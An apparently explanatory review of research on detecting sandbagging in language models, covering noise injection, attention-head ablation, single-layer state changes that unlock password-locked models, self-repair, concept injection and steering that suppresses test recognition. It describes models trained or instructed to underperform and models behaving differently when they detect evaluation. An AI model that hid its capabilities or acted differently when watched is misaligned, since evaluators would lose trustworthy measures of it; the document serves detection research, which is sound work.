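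After their auditing game ended, Taylor and colleagues tried a similar method on the game's two password-locked models. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where they weren't. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was too small and inconsistent to identify an underperforming model. The ratio had typically been about 2 in the team's tests of models following an instruction to underperform. The locked models' ratio may have been lower partly because they imitated a weaker model instead of choosing wrong answers, and imitation is less likely to push a score below chance.

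### Noise can improve honest models

Tice and colleagues assumed that noise would almost never substantially improve a model that was already doing its best. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found many such improvements. They made up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a set of training questions, and combined the answers of those 50 to new questions by vote. On competition mathematics, this raised the score of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, from 31.3% to 59.3%. OLMo's training data and methods are public, so Gan and Isola could check that nobody had deliberately trained it to underperform.

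Some of the improvement was superficial. On school mathematics problems, Gan and Isola compared another model's answers before and after the procedure. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had the right answer but wrote it in a form that the strict scoring program rejected. On another 12.3%, the procedure turned a wrong answer into a right one.

They interpret the results as evidence that a large model's weights are surrounded by many slightly different sets of weights, each of which is better at particular tasks. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains without changing any weights. Before a model writes each word or part of a word, it gives every candidate a score. For each version of the model, they added a fixed set of random numbers to these scores, so that it slightly favoured different words. They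 then selected versions and combined their answers by voting, as before. On one mathematics benchmark, this raised the score from 63.3% to 81.3%. The same number of versions with noisy weights scored 74.7%, and a vote among 50 ordinary answers from the undisturbed model scored 77.7%.

These gains came largely from variety and voting, which Tice and colleagues' test does not use. Their ratios for honest models were also small. Even so, noise may improve a model's performance by fixing the format of its answers or leading it to a better way of solving the problem, rather than by disabling a mechanism for holding back. An improvement is still useful for finding out what the model can do, but it is much weaker evidence that the model was sandbagging.

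### Switching off selected attention heads

Adding noise changes every weight, regardless of what the weight does. A more selective approach is to change only the parts of a model that behave differently when it underperforms.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Most layers contain dozens of *attention heads*, small units that carry information from one position in the text to another. Niyigaba and colleagues recorded the output of every head while a model answered the same questions both honestly and when instructed to underperform. They treated heads as connected if their outputs varied together, and sorted the heads into groups. In all four models they tested, heads had fewer connections within their own groups when the model was underperforming. Rewording the honest prompt had a much smaller effect.

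The team then *ablated* the heads that had lost the most connections, setting their output to zero at the last position before the answer. This raised Mistral-24B's score on ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, from 16.5% to 60.5%, while ablating the same number of random heads lowered it slightly, to an average of 14.1%. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 17.8% to 81.5%. When the models were answering general knowledge questions honestly, ablation lowered their scores by at most 1.25 percentage points.

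Ablation only takes something away, so it is hard to see how it could have supplied the answers. That makes these results better evidence of hidden knowledge than an equal gain from fine-tuning would be. The team also tried a version that trains small adjustments to the selected heads on four correct examples. They compared it with noise and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. These are the average scores on the science benchmark for models following an instruction to underperform:

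| Model | Undisturbed | Noise | LoRA fine-tuning | Trained changes to selected heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-24B | 16.5% | 45.5% | 85.9% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.8% | 74.7% | 74.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.5% | 53.3% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.5% | 30.3% | 80.4% | 87.4% |

The last row shows that an improvement ratio can be misleading. Noise multiplied Llama's average score by 4.7, but the result was only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing and 50 points below the fine-tuned score. The five runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is possible only if at least one run scored above 54%. So noise did reveal knowledge in at least one run, but an evaluator who tried it once could easily have missed it.

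Noise worked less well on password-locked models. It left the two Mistral models with ordinary locks at about 16% and the two with reinforced locks at almost zero. Trained changes to selected heads raised the models with ordinary locks to about 52% and those with reinforced locks to 57% and 39%.

The selective method needs more information than noise does. Finding the right heads requires comparing the underperforming model with an honest one, but an evaluator who can already make the model answer honestly has little need for the method. For the password-locked models, the team got around this problem by creating a substitute for the honest condition. They started the model's reply with a phrase that committed it to answering correctly. The substitute was usable because the phrase restored part of the hidden performance, but it might not work on every model.

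### Replacing one number at the right layer

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, changed a model's internal state between layers. This state is a list of several thousand numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to. They averaged it over questions answered honestly and over questions answered under an instruction or lock, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then moved an underperforming model's state along that direction until it matched the honest average, leaving everything else unchanged.

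They tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using instructions, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make them underperform. Their measure was

recovery = (score after the change − locked score) / (honest score − locked score).

Changing the state at one layer produced a recovery of at least 70% in 28 of 33 runs, with a median of 96%. Guessing can't explain recoveries this large. If a model scored 5% when locked and 90% when honest, switching to random guessing would give a recovery of only 24%.

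The choice of layer matters because, in Tan and colleagues' account, early layers record an intention to underperform and a later layer uses it to choose an answer. A change made too early gets overwritten, and one made after the answer is chosen has no effect. If this account is right, the best layer for the change should be close to the layer where the intention is recorded most strongly. Across the 33 runs, the positions of these two layers had a correlation of 0.84.

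In 11 of the 33 runs, changing many layers at once recovered less than changing only the best one. In one of those runs, recovery fell from about 100% to 44%. But changing a single layer failed in all 15 runs with reinforced locks, whose training altered the whole state across many layers.

For these models, Tan and colleagues stored the internal activity produced by reading the password and inserted it while the model read a question without the password. Performance recovered completely because, as they proved, this is mathematically equivalent to having the password in the prompt. Surprisingly, activity stored from a wrong password worked about as well, even when the wrong password shared no words with the real one, provided it had the same vertical bars at each end. By the same proof, typing a wrong password of this form into the prompt should also unlock the models. An evaluator might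 therefore unlock some models with a good guess at the password's format.

### When later layers compensate for a missing one

Language models can partly compensate for a missing part, as zebrafish may do for a mutated gene. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed the output of single attention layers from a language model with 7 billion weights while it completed factual statements. Later layers changed their output and partly made up for the loss. The researchers called this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. It occurred even though training had never involved switching off parts at random, which might have taught the model to cope with missing ones.

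In a simple example of how this *self-repair* can arise, one attention head adds 4 points to the right answer's score, other early parts add 2, and a later layer subtracts half the running total to keep the model from becoming overconfident. The final score is 6 − 3 = 3. With the head removed, the running total is 2, so the later layer subtracts only 1 and the final score is 1. If the layer had still subtracted 3, the score would have fallen by 4 points, to −1. It fell by 2 instead, so the later layer compensated for 50% of the loss.

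The later layer in this example follows the same rule throughout and cannot detect that a head is missing. Some self-repair in real models is just as mechanical. Before a model predicts the next word, it rescales its internal state to a standard size. Removing one part usually makes the state smaller, so the rescaling strengthens everything that remains. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda found that this could restore up to 30% of a removed head's direct effect. They observed self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly from one text to another and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

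To measure self-repair, an experimenter can remove a part twice, once with the later layers held at their original activity and once with them free to respond. The difference between the two results is the amount of repair. Without the first measurement, a small drop in performance could mean that the part did little or that other parts compensated. Niyigaba and colleagues' finding that ablation hardly affected honest answers has this ambiguity. They checked that the selected heads were about as active as others, so the heads were not idle, but later layers may have compensated for their removal.

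### Asking a model about a change to its own activity

In another kind of experiment, researchers add something to a model's activity and ask the model whether it notices. In October 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, published experiments using *concept injection*. He found the pattern of activity associated with a concept by comparing the model's activity on text that involved the concept with its activity on other text. He then added the pattern during a conversation unrelated to the concept, in which he had told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.

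Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate was probably below 3%, so a report of an injected thought was at least moderately good evidence that there was one. The 20% figure is somewhat biased upward because it comes from the most favourable settings.

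Naming the injected concept does not show that the model detected anything unusual, because adding the pattern for "bread" makes a model more likely to write about bread anyway. The model sometimes reported an injected thought before it had written anything related to the concept, which is more informative because it could not have inferred the injection from its own reply. To check whether injection made the model more likely to say yes to any question, Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. Injection did not make the model answer yes to them.

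Later in 2025, Hahami and colleagues repeated the main experiment on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also got a rate of 20%. But the ability largely disappeared when they reworded the question or asked the model to pick the injected concept from a list. The model could classify the strength of an injection into four levels with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. A model could do this by responding to the size of a disturbance without access to its content.

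Nobody trained these models during the experiments, so whatever allowed them to report the injections was already there. Its role under ordinary conditions is less clear. Like an electrode in a nervous system, an injected pattern can produce a state that normal input never would, and a model that can detect such a state may not be able to report its ordinary activity accurately.

### Making a model behave as if nobody were testing it

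A language model can sometimes recognize that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. One response is *steering*, in which an experimenter finds the pattern of activity associated with being tested and suppresses it, or adds the pattern associated with ordinary use. It is hard to tell whether the steered model is showing its ordinary behaviour or has entered a new state.

The clearest evidence comes from models that researchers have trained to behave in a known way. Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, a kind of label, to its programs more often when it detected a test than when it treated the task as coming from real users. With steering, the model behaved as it did in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. They had taken the steering pattern from the model before this training, so they could have found it without knowing about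 the habit.

Tan and colleagues' reinforcement learning models answered correctly in ordinary contexts and wrongly when the prompt announced an evaluation. Training used six wordings of the announcement, and the test used a seventh. Changing the models' internal state at one layer restored at least 70% of the lost performance in 13 of 15 runs.

In both cases, the researchers could independently observe the behaviour that steering brought back, but evaluators of a new model usually can't. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed activity in the model related to recognizing tests, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The unsteered model may have behaved better because it recognized the tests. But the suppressed patterns might also have had other functions, such as making the model cautious about suspicious requests, and removing that caution would cause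 misbehaviour that ordinary users would never see. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that changing activity along a direction can alter a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

This ambiguity is worse for misbehaviour than for skills. A disturbed model is very unlikely to solve 30 mathematics problems by accident, so success shows that it has the skill. But it could easily start behaving badly because the disturbance has damaged its judgement.

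One useful control is to add random patterns of the same strength. If a model misbehaves in 1% of tests normally, 8% with steering and 7% with random patterns, most of the increase probably comes from the disturbance itself. Another is to steer the model in conversations that it already treats as ordinary use. If steering only removes the model's recognition of a test, its behavior should change little in those conversations.

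The most direct check is to compare the steered model with records of real use. For common behaviour, this may not take many conversations. But if a model misbehaves once in 100,000 conversations, an evaluator would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once.
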